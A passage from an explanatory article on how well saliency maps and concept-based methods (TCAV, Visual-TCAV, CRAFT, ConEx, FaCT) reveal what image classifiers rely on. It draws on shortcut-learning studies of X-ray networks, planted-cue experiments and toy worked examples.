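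|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the marker from the negative image | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the marker from the positive image | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The third edit tested a difference in patient positioning, since shoulders tended to appear at the upper border of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. These figures come from individual examples, so they show that the cues could have a very large effect but not how large it usually was.

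Saliency maps are still needed after testing at a new hospital. That test had already exposed the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that it isn't enough, because some shortcuts also work elsewhere. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in radiographs from new hospitals, and either could correlate with the diagnosis at both the original and new hospitals. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

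A second COVID-19 example shows that the choice of map can change what a developer concludes about a network. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined one network's correct positive predictions. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edge of the heart. Finer gradient maps highlighted similar areas, but also monitor wiring, tubes and annotations, which a developer with only the Grad-CAM maps could have missed. However, gradient maps tend to pick up sharp edges, and the paper describes these extra highlights only as possible shortcuts.

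Even when a saliency map correctly locates a cue, the developer may not know what to fix. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a Grad-CAM map showed that a COVID-19 classifier relied heavily on the letter "R" in the corner of a radiograph. The paper suggests that newer X-ray machines may add the letter more often, that hospitals in badly affected regions may use such machines, or that staff may place the marker differently when a patient lies face down. If the machines also differ in brightness or contrast, a network trained on images with the letter removed could learn those differences instead.

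### Tests with planted cues

These cases are mostly successes, and people rarely publish a check that missed something. Researchers can plant a cue to measure how often maps reveal it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted birds onto photographs of the sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs. When they removed the animals, the network still gave the label paired with the background 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background as a cue.

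Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. They used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. On a looser standard, which weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. They concluded that the methods could identify the background cue. This seems right for most of the methods, though the second set of scores is higher partly because the standard was looser.

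Saliency maps were much less useful for finding another fault in the training data, wrong labels. A wrong label doesn't necessarily change which parts of an image the network uses as evidence. When Adebayo and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the training images, the maps for those images closely resembled the maps from a network trained with the correct labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw images, predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

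| Maps shown | Median rating, normal network | Median rating, network relying on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most testers of the faulty network noticed that the maps did not mark the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the network. A developer with a rule about where the evidence should lie might be stricter, which is a further reason to state the rule in advance.

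### Cues that nobody suspects

In the sky-and-bamboo experiment, the researchers knew which cue to look for and measured the maps on images that contained it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens without that knowledge. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand radiographs, knee radiographs or dog photographs. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the class with the planted cue. They called a network "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

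Their results for the tag on hand radiographs, again measured with SSIM, show a serious problem with false alarms. A high score in the first two columns of numbers means the map resembled one that marked only the tag.

| Method | Tag present, network relies on it | Tag present, network does not rely on it | No tag, similarity between the two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
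| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when it didn't. On dog photographs, the input gradient scored 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't. A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it until someone has removed or inserted the tag and measured the effect. Guided Backpropagation scored highest for detection and also gave the most false alarms on the radiographs, possibly because it mostly traces sharp edges, as the 2018 randomisation tests suggested.

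The last column represents a developer who only has images without the tag. If the maps from a faulty and a normal network look alike, the developer can't detect the fault from them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reliably reveal the fault in this situation. The Guided Backpropagation maps were very similar, but the other methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb. Even so, a person who saw only the faulty network's maps might not realise that anything was wrong. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the cue was present.

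The stronger evidence is a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5 after seeing predictions alone or predictions with explanations. Without a warning, no kind of explanation led them to reject the faulty classifier conclusively. Their median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad maps, compared with 4 for predictions alone. The warned group's median with SmoothGrad maps was also 3. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV, which measures the effect of a user-named concept, rejected the classifier, giving it a median rating of 2.

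The study's practical advice is to compute the map on an image that contains the suspected cue, for the class associated with that cue. This is easy when someone already suspects a specific cue, such as a hospital tag. If the cue is unknown, the developer must hope that a sample of images contains it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than these results suggest. They first criticised the similarity scores because, on simple images of hearts and ovals, maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the detection measure, close to the perfect score of 1 for ideal maps. They proposed training a second classifier to judge from a map whether the network it explains relies on a spurious cue. The score is this classifier's accuracy on maps from new networks, and guessing would score 0.5.

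For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and 30 of each to test it. Its accuracy was 0.80 for a small square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise spread over the whole image. Even on images of the affected class without the cue, its accuracy was 0.84, 0.90 and 0.86, respectively.

So maps can contain traces of a cue even when the image doesn't show it. But the second classifier learned from maps of networks whose faults were already known, and a developer facing an unknown fault has no such maps. Cardozo and colleagues also say that people often cannot see the information. Their result is a reason to develop better tools for analysing maps, but it does little to weaken the finding about human inspection.

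Some saliency methods may be somewhat better than others at revealing a background cue. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) also used a network with a planted background cue and found a smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients more promising for revealing it than the plain version.

### Cues on the object or without a location

If the yellow head in the toy photograph came from a camera with a yellow colour cast, and only class A photographs came from that camera, Model 1 would be relying on the camera. Yet a map could mark the bird's head, where the developer expected legitimate evidence. The same difficulty arises when a model relies on the object's texture. A colour cast or noise over the whole image has no specific location, so the map may be spread out or fall on whatever object is present.

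To test such a cue, the developer has to change the property itself, as in the colour-swapping test on school buses and minivans. But the developer first has to guess which property to change, and the map may not show this.

Some cues are invisible as well as diffuse. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that would let them do this reliably. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, look for such cues by comparing maps from three networks:

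- the network under examination;
- a reference network trained for the same task on data balanced by sex;
- a network trained to predict sex.

The method, OSCAR, divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their average map value. It then combines the rankings over the whole test set. Call the three combined rankings u, w and v, in the order of the list. OSCAR removes from u and v whatever a linear fit on w can predict, and calculates the correlation between the remainders:

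shortcut alignment = corr(u − fit of u on w, v − fit of v on w)

A high value means that the examined network and the sex-predicting network emphasise similar regions, beyond what would be expected from the reference network. In tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations varied with how strongly sex was associated with the label in the training data. They could also distinguish cues confined to a few regions from diffuse ones.

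Combining the rankings can hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the alignment for each image and then groups images with similar patterns, much as SpRAy does. It tested convolutional networks and vision transformers on five datasets and found several patterns within the same dataset, with different error rates. Weakening the regions linked to the shortcut while strengthening those linked to the task generally reduced performance differences between subgroups.

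Both methods need two extra networks and labels for the suspected attribute. They can find where an attribute such as sex may enter the decision, but the developer must already suspect that attribute. The evidence is also correlational, since two networks can emphasise the same region but respond to different properties of it. In the 2026 method, a region can contribute to the alignment because both networks rank it lower than expected, so the shortcut map can include regions that the networks did not rely on.

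*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) connects a test image to particular regions of training images. It tests this method by pairing a patch with the label "dog", adding the patch to pictures of ships, and measuring how much of the brightest tenth of the map falls on the patch. The method comes closer to explaining how the network learned the cue, but the test still uses a cue that the researchers chose. *RoentMod* (2025), which edits chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, notes that saliency maps have identified visible shortcuts in medical networks, but only after experts reviewed large sets of maps by hand.

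### When a region map is enough

For a developer who wants to know whether a network relies on something it shouldn't, a map of regions is enough, together with an edit to confirm it, under these conditions:

- The developer can name a region where no legitimate evidence could lie. The corner with the copyright tag qualifies, but the face of a doctor does not, and the wooden hurdles depend on where people will use the classifier.
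- The cue is visible and has a definite place outside the object. Blur, noise, colour casts and the object's own texture fail this condition.
- The inspected images include some with the cue, and the maps are for the class that goes with it. If nobody suspects a particular cue, this means examining many maps, preferably after sorting them into groups.
- The map method responds to what the network has learned and works on that type of network.
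- Removing or inserting the cue changes the decision by more than similar edits elsewhere in the image do.
- The developer only has to decide whether the network needs repair, not what to change in the training data.

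## What a map of regions leaves out

When a map marks part of the object, such as a bird's head, instead of a tag in the corner, users may still want to know what about that part led to the label. The argument that a saliency map can't answer this has three premises:

1. A saliency map assigns an amount to each place in the image.
2. One place usually holds several properties, such as a colour, a shape and a texture.
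3. Two networks can use different properties of the same place and still give that place the same amount.

If these three premises are true, someone who has only the map can't work out which property affected the classifier's output. Müller's (2024) review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, likewise notes that maps show users where a network attends but not what it does with the information there. The first premise is true by definition, and the second is hard to dispute for photographs. The third needs a proof, and one pair of models is enough.

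### Two models with the same map

The two toy models of the yellow-headed, masked bird in front of reeds provide such a pair. Here, the amount for a region is how far the class A score falls when a program blanks out that region.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount for the head (colour + mask) | 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 | 1 + 2 = 3.0 |
| Amount for the background (reeds) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores for A and B, original photograph | 3.5 and 2.5 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
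| Scores for A and B, only the mask removed | 3.0 and 2.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| Label without the mask | A | B |

The models produce the same map, scores and label for this photograph, but they would label the same bird differently without its mask. An ornithologist can't predict from the map alone which label that bird would get.

The proof treats the head as a single region. A sharper map could distinguish the two models by separating the pixels of the mask from the yellow feathers around them. But it may still not show whether a model relies on the mask's darkness, its outline or its position relative to the eye, because higher resolution helps only when the properties occupy different pixels.

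Sometimes a region has only one property that the classifier could plausibly be using, as with Zednik's handwritten digits, and then the map is enough. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review of several projects by a team at Oregon State University, describes a similar case. A high-resolution map of a COVID-19 classifier highlighted a printed character in the corner of a radiograph, where Grad-CAM had vaguely highlighted the chest. When the team blurred the chest and left the character visible, the network still predicted COVID-19. That region contained little besides the character, but an animal's head or a lung usually has several properties the classifier could be using.

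### Maps of many photographs

Another objection is that a user can compare two maps to identify the property that a single map could not reveal. Suppose a second photograph shows a bird with a yellow head and no mask, and the head gets 2.5 from Model 1 and 1 from Model 2. Subtracting these scores from 3.0 gives the mask's contribution, which is 0.5 in Model 1 and 2 in Model 2.

This works under three conditions, and real collections of images often fail at least one of them.

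- The photographs must show one property without the other. If every yellow-headed bird in the collection has a mask, the head always gets 3.0, and further maps add nothing.
- The amounts must be comparable between maps. Many programs rescale each map so that its brightest point has the value 1. The head would then be equally bright everywhere, and the second photograph would separate the models only by the brightness of the reeds (0.20 for Model 1 and 0.50 for Model 2).
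- The properties must contribute separately. Imagine a third model whose class A score is 3cp + 0.5r, so that the head counts only when it is both yellow and masked. Comparing the original with a photograph without the mask would credit all 3.0 points to the mask. Comparing it with a photograph without the yellow would credit the same 3.0 points to the colour.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that reaching a conclusion about a class from saliency maps also takes work, because each map covers one picture and people have to go through the maps by hand. If the ears are brighter on one cat's map than on another's, it is hard to say how much ears matter for "cat" in general. This is part of their case for TCAV, which scores a named concept over a whole class.

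Many maps can therefore help narrow down which property a model uses, if the images vary in the right way. But if the images differ in only one property, the maps may not be needed. Removing the mask lowers the class A score by 0.5 in Model 1 and by 2 in Model 2, so the scores alone show how much each model relies on the mask.

### Amounts that don't predict behaviour

The toy models' scores are weighted sums, so a method that assigned separate amounts to the colour and the mask would describe the models completely. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is not true of neural networks in general.

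The theorem covers methods that have both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the amounts assigned to the features add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the amount it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values from game theory.

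Pick a feature, any amount for it, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a sufficiently rich family of models contains one with exactly that amount and exactly that response. Now suppose that a user wants to decide between two possible responses, for example "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". For any rule that relies only on the amount,

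specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first answer when that answer is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it switches to the second answer when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule of this kind guarantees better results than guessing.

The amounts that Integrated Gradients assigns depend partly on how the model behaves far from the image, near the baseline. Take the one-input function f(x) = 0.8x² − x with baseline 0. At x = 1 the output is −0.2, compared with 0 at the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives x the amount −0.2. Raising x to 1.1 increases the output to about −0.13, so the negative amount doesn't mean that more of x would lower the output.

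The theorem concerns guarantees, not how often trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, retraining ten networks for each dataset. On image data, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting which features the output was sensitive to. However, the features were single pixels, which matter much less to most users than a head or a mask. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is reliable for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times with altered inputs, much like removing the mask in the toy example.

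### The husky and the flute

Rudin gives an example in which a network's maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looked essentially the same for a single photograph of a dog. The maps therefore don't explain why the dog should be classified as a husky rather than a flute.

The toy models show how this can happen even when the map is accurate. In Model 2, the head adds 3 points to class A and 2 to class B, and the reeds add 0.5 to each. The maps for both classes are bright on the head and dim on the reeds, but the head's points come mostly from the mask for class A and entirely from the colour for class B.

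Rudin suggests a different cause: saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class. She also objects to publishing maps only for the correct label. A reader who saw only the map for "husky" would probably find it convincing, even if the maps were identical for every class and the network were wrong every time.

Her example is one photograph with one kind of map (an attention map), so it doesn't show that maps usually fail in this way. Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for "cat" and "dog" when both animals were in the picture, but that was an easier case because each class had its own object. When two classes are both plausible labels for one animal, the evidence for both is likely to lie on the same body. A user can check for this by also requesting the map for the runner-up class. Contrastive maps go further by marking what separates the two classes.

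### Reasons that viewers supply

An expert might be able to infer the property from the region alone. An ornithologist who knows that the mask distinguishes species A will see the marked head and think of the mask. This is right for Model 2 but wrong for Model 1, and the expert can't tell which from the map. Their knowledge is about birds, not the network, so the inference is safe only if there is separate evidence that the network learned the same property that experts use. High accuracy is weak evidence of this when the test photographs show the colour and the mask together. The network's reason may not matter to an expert who only wants to know where to look, because they can then judge the head for themselves.

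Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of how people fill this gap. They propose that people start by assuming that an AI system decides as they would. When people see a map, they compare it with the region they themselves would have marked for each possible label. For a map e of image x, the theory gives the viewer's belief that the network chose class c as

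P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) · exp(−λ(1 − s_c))

Here P(c | x) is the viewer's belief in class c before seeing the map, s_c is the similarity between the map and the region people would mark for class c, and λ controls how strongly a poor match counts against a class. Suppose a viewer thinks two classes are equally likely, the similarities are 0.9 and 0.4, and λ is 5. The viewer's belief in the better-matching class then rises from 50% to about 92%.

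Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images, 59 of which the network had misclassified. Some participants guessed which of two labels the network had chosen, with or without a map. Others outlined the regions they considered important for each label. The theory's predictions for each image correlated strongly with the guesses of people who had seen maps (0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking).

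The study measured beliefs about labels, not about properties, so applying it to the masked bird is an extrapolation. But it suggests that if a viewer would recognise the bird by its mask and the map highlights the head, they will assume the network used the mask too. They would feel that this reason came from the map, when they had supplied it themselves. This may also help explain why the Oregon State team often found that heat maps increased people's trust in a network but left their predictions of its output no better, or even worse.

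### Image or caption?

The same difficulty may affect questions about location. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture. For one network, the word always named the class. For others, random words such as "rabbit" replaced some or all of the correct captions. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions. A network that still did well must have relied on the picture, so the researchers could tell roughly what each network was using. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption.

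Fifty people recruited online viewed maps from two of the networks, one trained with captions that were always correct and the other with captions that were always random. Each person worked with one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four images with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales.

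The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other kind did not. For cabs, participants who saw maps from the network trained with correct captions thought the caption mattered more. Those who saw maps from the other network noticed no difference in importance, even though its random captions could not have helped it identify a cab. People were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

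A caption and the object beside it occupy different places, so this result doesn't illustrate the argument from premises. The participants had to answer a question about location and still did no better than chance, possibly because they had to compare a small strip of bright letters with fainter marks spread over a large object. People may not be good at adding up brightness. The students who looked at LIME maps of wolves had an easier task, because those maps showed a few whole segments of the image.

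The experiment was small and used only two map methods. The TCAV scores agreed with what the networks relied on, but the participants judged only the maps, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do better with TCAV.

### Several regions that each suffice

A single map can also fail to show how regions work together. Suppose h and t are 1 when a bird's head and tail, respectively, are visible and 0 when they are hidden. One network's score is h × t, which is 1 only if both parts are visible. Another's is h + t − h × t, which is 1 if at least one part is visible. With both parts visible and a baseline of h = t = 0, Integrated Gradients gives each part 0.5 in both networks. But if a branch hides the tail, the first network's score drops to 0 and the second's stays at 1.

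*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Structured Attention Graphs (SAGs) to show this difference. The method divides the image into a 7×7 grid and searches for minimal sufficient explanations. Each is a set of patches that keeps the network's confidence at 90% or more of its original level when everything else is hidden, but not if any patch in the set is removed. The method selects up to three sets with little overlap and places each at the top of a graph. Below each set, the graph shows what remains after removing one patch, with the new confidence. Patches continue to be removed until the confidence falls below 40%. A reader can see that any one of the top sets is enough, and which patches within a set matter most.

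About 80% of the ImageNet photographs had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the image. It is less clear how many have several separate sets. The most thorough search found more than one set in about 18% of images when the sets could not share a patch, and in about 31% when they could share one. The paper also reports an average of nearly two sets per image without overlap, which doesn't fit the 18%. The percentages seem more reliable than the average, since Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) ran the SAG program on a similar network in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, and their counts come to 17%.

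Chockler and colleagues object that SAG can accept a region even if another class would score higher on it. Their own program, MultEX, requires the original label to come first, and it isn't restricted to a grid. These are the shares of 3,923 ImageNet photographs with more than one separate sufficient region, calculated from their counts for ResNet-50:

| Program and requirement | More than one region |
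|---|---|
| SAG, at least 90% of the original confidence | 30% |
| MultEX, at least 90% of the original confidence, label ranked first | 48% |
| MultEX, label ranked first at any confidence | 92% |

What a map of regions leaves out depends heavily on what counts as sufficient. In one photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "tennis racket", two of the regions included part of the racket, but a third showed only the player's shorts. With only the shorts visible, the network gave "tennis racket" a confidence of 0.25, slightly more than for either of the other two regions. A single map could easily have missed the shorts. But a mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data, so a confidence of 0.25 is weak evidence that the shorts affected the decision on the whole photograph.

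Shitole and colleagues tested whether the graphs help people by giving 60 engineering students ten photographs each. For each photograph, the students saw two versions with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought the network would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered first without an explanation, then with a SAG, a Grad-CAM map or a map from I-GOS, a method that searches for a mask.

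| Explanation | Average correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| SAG | 8.6 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 |

Students with SAGs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the other groups were about equally confident either way. Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graphs and scored significantly lower than those with the full version.

The choice of task explains part of the difference. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the study used images with several sufficient regions, where a single map should do worst. The questions were about hidden patches, and SAGs show the network's confidence when patches are hidden. Reading SAGs took 70% longer than reading heat maps. An earlier design did not improve people's answers until the team added highlighting to connect each question to the relevant parts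 of the graph. The study is good evidence that people can learn from a SAG how regions combine, at least when the display guides them.

A SAG still consists of patches, so the original argument applies to it too. With only the head visible, both toy models give class A 3 points and class B 2. With only the reeds visible, both give each class 0.5. Their graphs would therefore be identical, and a reader still couldn't tell whether a model had used the yellow or the mask.

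## Naming the property the network responds to

The two toy models both give the bird's head 3 points towards class A, and a map of regions can't show how those points divide between the yellow colour and the dark mask. An explanation in terms of concepts would list the contributions separately:

| Concept | Points for class A, Model 1 | Points for class A, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow colour | 2.5 | 1 |
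| Dark mask | 0.5 | 2 |
| Reeds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Together with the score for class B, this is enough to predict how each model would label the bird without its mask.

A concept is a visual property that a person can recognise, such as "striped" or "yellow head". The toy models have a variable for each concept, but a real network has only activations, so a concept-based method first has to identify how the activations represent the concept. Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. In a layer with two channels, each image's activations would be a point on a graph with one axis per channel. If the points for images of yellow heads lie mostly to the upper right of the others, "towards the upper right" is the direction for "yellow head". The same idea applies to real layers, which have many more channels.

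### TCAV: testing a concept the user chooses

TCAV stands for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. In the paper that introduced it, Kim and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The user collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. Neither set has to come from the training data.
2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. It then trains a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v perpendicular to the boundary, pointing to the concept's side, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
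3. For each image x of the class in question, such as a zebra, the program calculates how the class score would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction v:

   S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

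For example, if the gradient for one zebra photograph is (3, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, which is positive. If 80 out of 100 zebra photographs give a positive value, the TCAV score for "striped" is 0.8. The calculation resembles the input gradient, but it measures the effect of a small change in a concept instead of a pixel.

Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the second step many times, typically 500, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of a widely used network, this test removed the concept "dotted", which had a high score for zebras.

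The remaining concepts included desirable ones, such as red for fire engines, and ones that suggest bias, such as "female" for aprons. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered for "dumbbell", probably because the training photographs often show someone holding a dumbbell. TCAV's scores were also accurate for the networks trained on captioned photographs.

A medical example shows why naming a property can be more useful than highlighting a location. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the network often graded grade 1 eyes as 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to make the network give those aneurysms less importance for grade 1. A saliency map that highlighted a patch of the retina would not have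 suggested this change. However, this was one doctor's opinion, and nobody reported making the change.

A serious weakness of TCAV is that it counts only whether S(x) is positive. In the toy models, S for class A is 2.5 for yellow and 0.5 for the mask in Model 1, and 1 for yellow and 2 for the mask in Model 2. All four values are positive for every image, so all four TCAV scores are 1 and can't distinguish the models, although the values of S could. The score also describes a whole class, so it can't explain the label of one photograph.

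### Visual-TCAV: adding a place and an amount

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, address both problems. They calculate the concept's direction more simply, by subtracting the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. Averaging the result over all positions leaves one weight p_i for each channel F_i, and these weights give a concept map:

M = ReLU(Σ_i p_i F_i)

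The map has the same form as a Grad-CAM map, but its weights come from examples of the concept instead of a class score. It therefore shows where the network detects "spotted", whatever class it predicts. The method scales the map so that 0 corresponds to a typical strong activation in the random images and 1 to a typical strong activation in the concept images. This makes brightness comparable between photographs, which rescaling each map to its own brightest point would not do.

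To find out how much the concept mattered for a class, the method applies Integrated Gradients to the channels instead of the pixels. It keeps the positive values, scales them to give G_i, and calculates

a = Σ_positions [ M × Σ_i p_i G_i ]

with M and p_i scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A concept gets a large amount only if it is present and the channels that go with it raise the class score in the same place. When a network labelled an ox "dalmatian", this calculation attributed more than half of the dalmatian score to "spotted".

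De Santis and colleagues tested the amounts on networks where they knew the approximate answer. They trained five networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, adding a tag (a coloured square with a letter) to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They tested each network on images with the wrong tag. A network that made many errors there must have relied on the tags. The amounts for the cucumber and for the "T" tag followed the errors closely. TCAV gave high scores to both objects and tags in every network trained with tags, so it did not show which mattered more.

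These amounts don't add up to the class score, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap. A user can compare the amounts but can't treat them as shares of the decision.

### CRP and CRAFT: concepts from inside the network

TCAV and Visual-TCAV test only the concepts that a user suggests. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP; Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) instead treats each of the network's own channels as a concept. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) describes CRP as using layer-wise relevance propagation to find the channels that contributed most to a prediction. For each channel, CRP produces a map of the image and selects other images in which that channel was most relevant. A person then decides what those images have in common.

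The weak point in naming what a channel responds to is the assumption that one channel stands for one concept. A channel may respond to several unrelated things, and a concept may be spread over several channels.

CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues also published in 2023, avoids that assumption by looking for recurring combinations of channels. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations A as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

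A ≈ U W

Each row of A holds the channel activations for one piece of an image. Each row of W is a recurring combination of channels, treated as a concept. The entries of U measure how strongly each concept appears in each piece. A person still has to name the concepts by looking at examples.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) makes two criticisms of CRAFT. First, CRAFT finds a separate set of concepts for each class, so it can't easily show that two classes share a concept. Second, the network doesn't use the extracted concepts to make its prediction, so CRAFT has to estimate their importance and location afterwards, and either estimate can be wrong.

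### ConEx step by step

Elisha and colleagues designed ConEx to find, name and locate concepts without anyone choosing examples. It works as follows:

1. **Propose concepts.** GPT-4o, a language model, lists visual attributes for each class. For the green heron, these include "dark glossy cap", "long sharp beak" and "yellow legs".
2. **Check them against images.** GroundedSAM, a program that outlines whatever a phrase describes, looks for each attribute in images of the class. ConEx requires an attribute to appear in at least 15% of the images and also sets a minimum of 20% for overlap with the object's outline. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.
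3. **Find a direction.** ConEx takes 100 outlined segments that show concept k and 100 that show other concepts. The direction is the difference between their average activations, CAV_k = μ_k⁺ − μ_k⁻. The network sees only the segment, not the rest of the photograph.
4. **Locate the concept.** Averaging the direction over positions gives a weight v_h for each channel A_h. The concept map is M_k = ReLU(Σ_h v_h A_h), which ConEx then scales to lie between 0 and 1.
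5. **Connect it to the class.** Layer-wise relevance propagation gives each channel a relevance R_h for class c. The importance map for the concept is

   I_k = M_k × Σ_h ReLU(v_h) R_h

6. **Weight it.** ConEx blanks out the places where M_k is above its average and records how far the probability p of the class falls:

   w_k = [p(x) − p(x without k)] / p(x)

7. **Combine the maps.** The final map is Σ_k w_k I_k.

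Suppose each toy model has one channel per concept, active only where the concept appears, and ConEx finds every direction perfectly. Classes A and B score 3.5 and 2.5, so class A has a probability of 0.73. Blanking out the head reduces both scores to 0.5 and the probability of class A to 0.50, so the head's weight is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.73, or about 0.32.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance map for "yellow", at the head | 2.5 | 1 |
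| Importance map for "mask", at the head | 0.5 | 2 |
| Weight for either concept | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Final map at the head | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The importance maps for the individual concepts distinguish the two models. The final map adds the concepts together, which hides the difference again, and the weights can't restore it because blanking out the head removes the yellow and the mask at once. Someone who wants to know which property mattered should therefore look at the individual maps. The weights do help with the reeds. Blanking out the reeds leaves the probability at 0.73, so their weight is 0, as it should be for something that adds equally to both classes.

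On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.1 on the insertion test and 8.5 on the deletion test, compared with 54.8 and 12.7 for Grad-CAM. The next-best method was much closer, at 58.0 and 9.5. These tests use only the final map, so they would give the same result if all the concept names were shuffled. ConEx also did best on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable parts. The concepts there were body parts such as the beak and tail, each in its own place, so the test gives little evidence about whether ConEx can distinguish two properties of the same part.

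A separate measure compares each direction with the activations of segments that ConEx had not used to calculate it, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. ConEx averaged 0.68 on ResNet-50, and three older methods averaged 0.49 to 0.56. This is better evidence that a direction represents something consistent. But the measure still relies on the outlines and their labels, so it could miss a mistake that GroundedSAM makes every time.

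### FaCT: concepts inside the computation

FaCT makes the network calculate its class scores from concepts, so a concept's importance doesn't have to be estimated afterwards. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues start with a B-cos network, whose layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights that depends on that input. A chain of such layers can be written as one multiplication, so every output splits exactly into contributions from the inputs.

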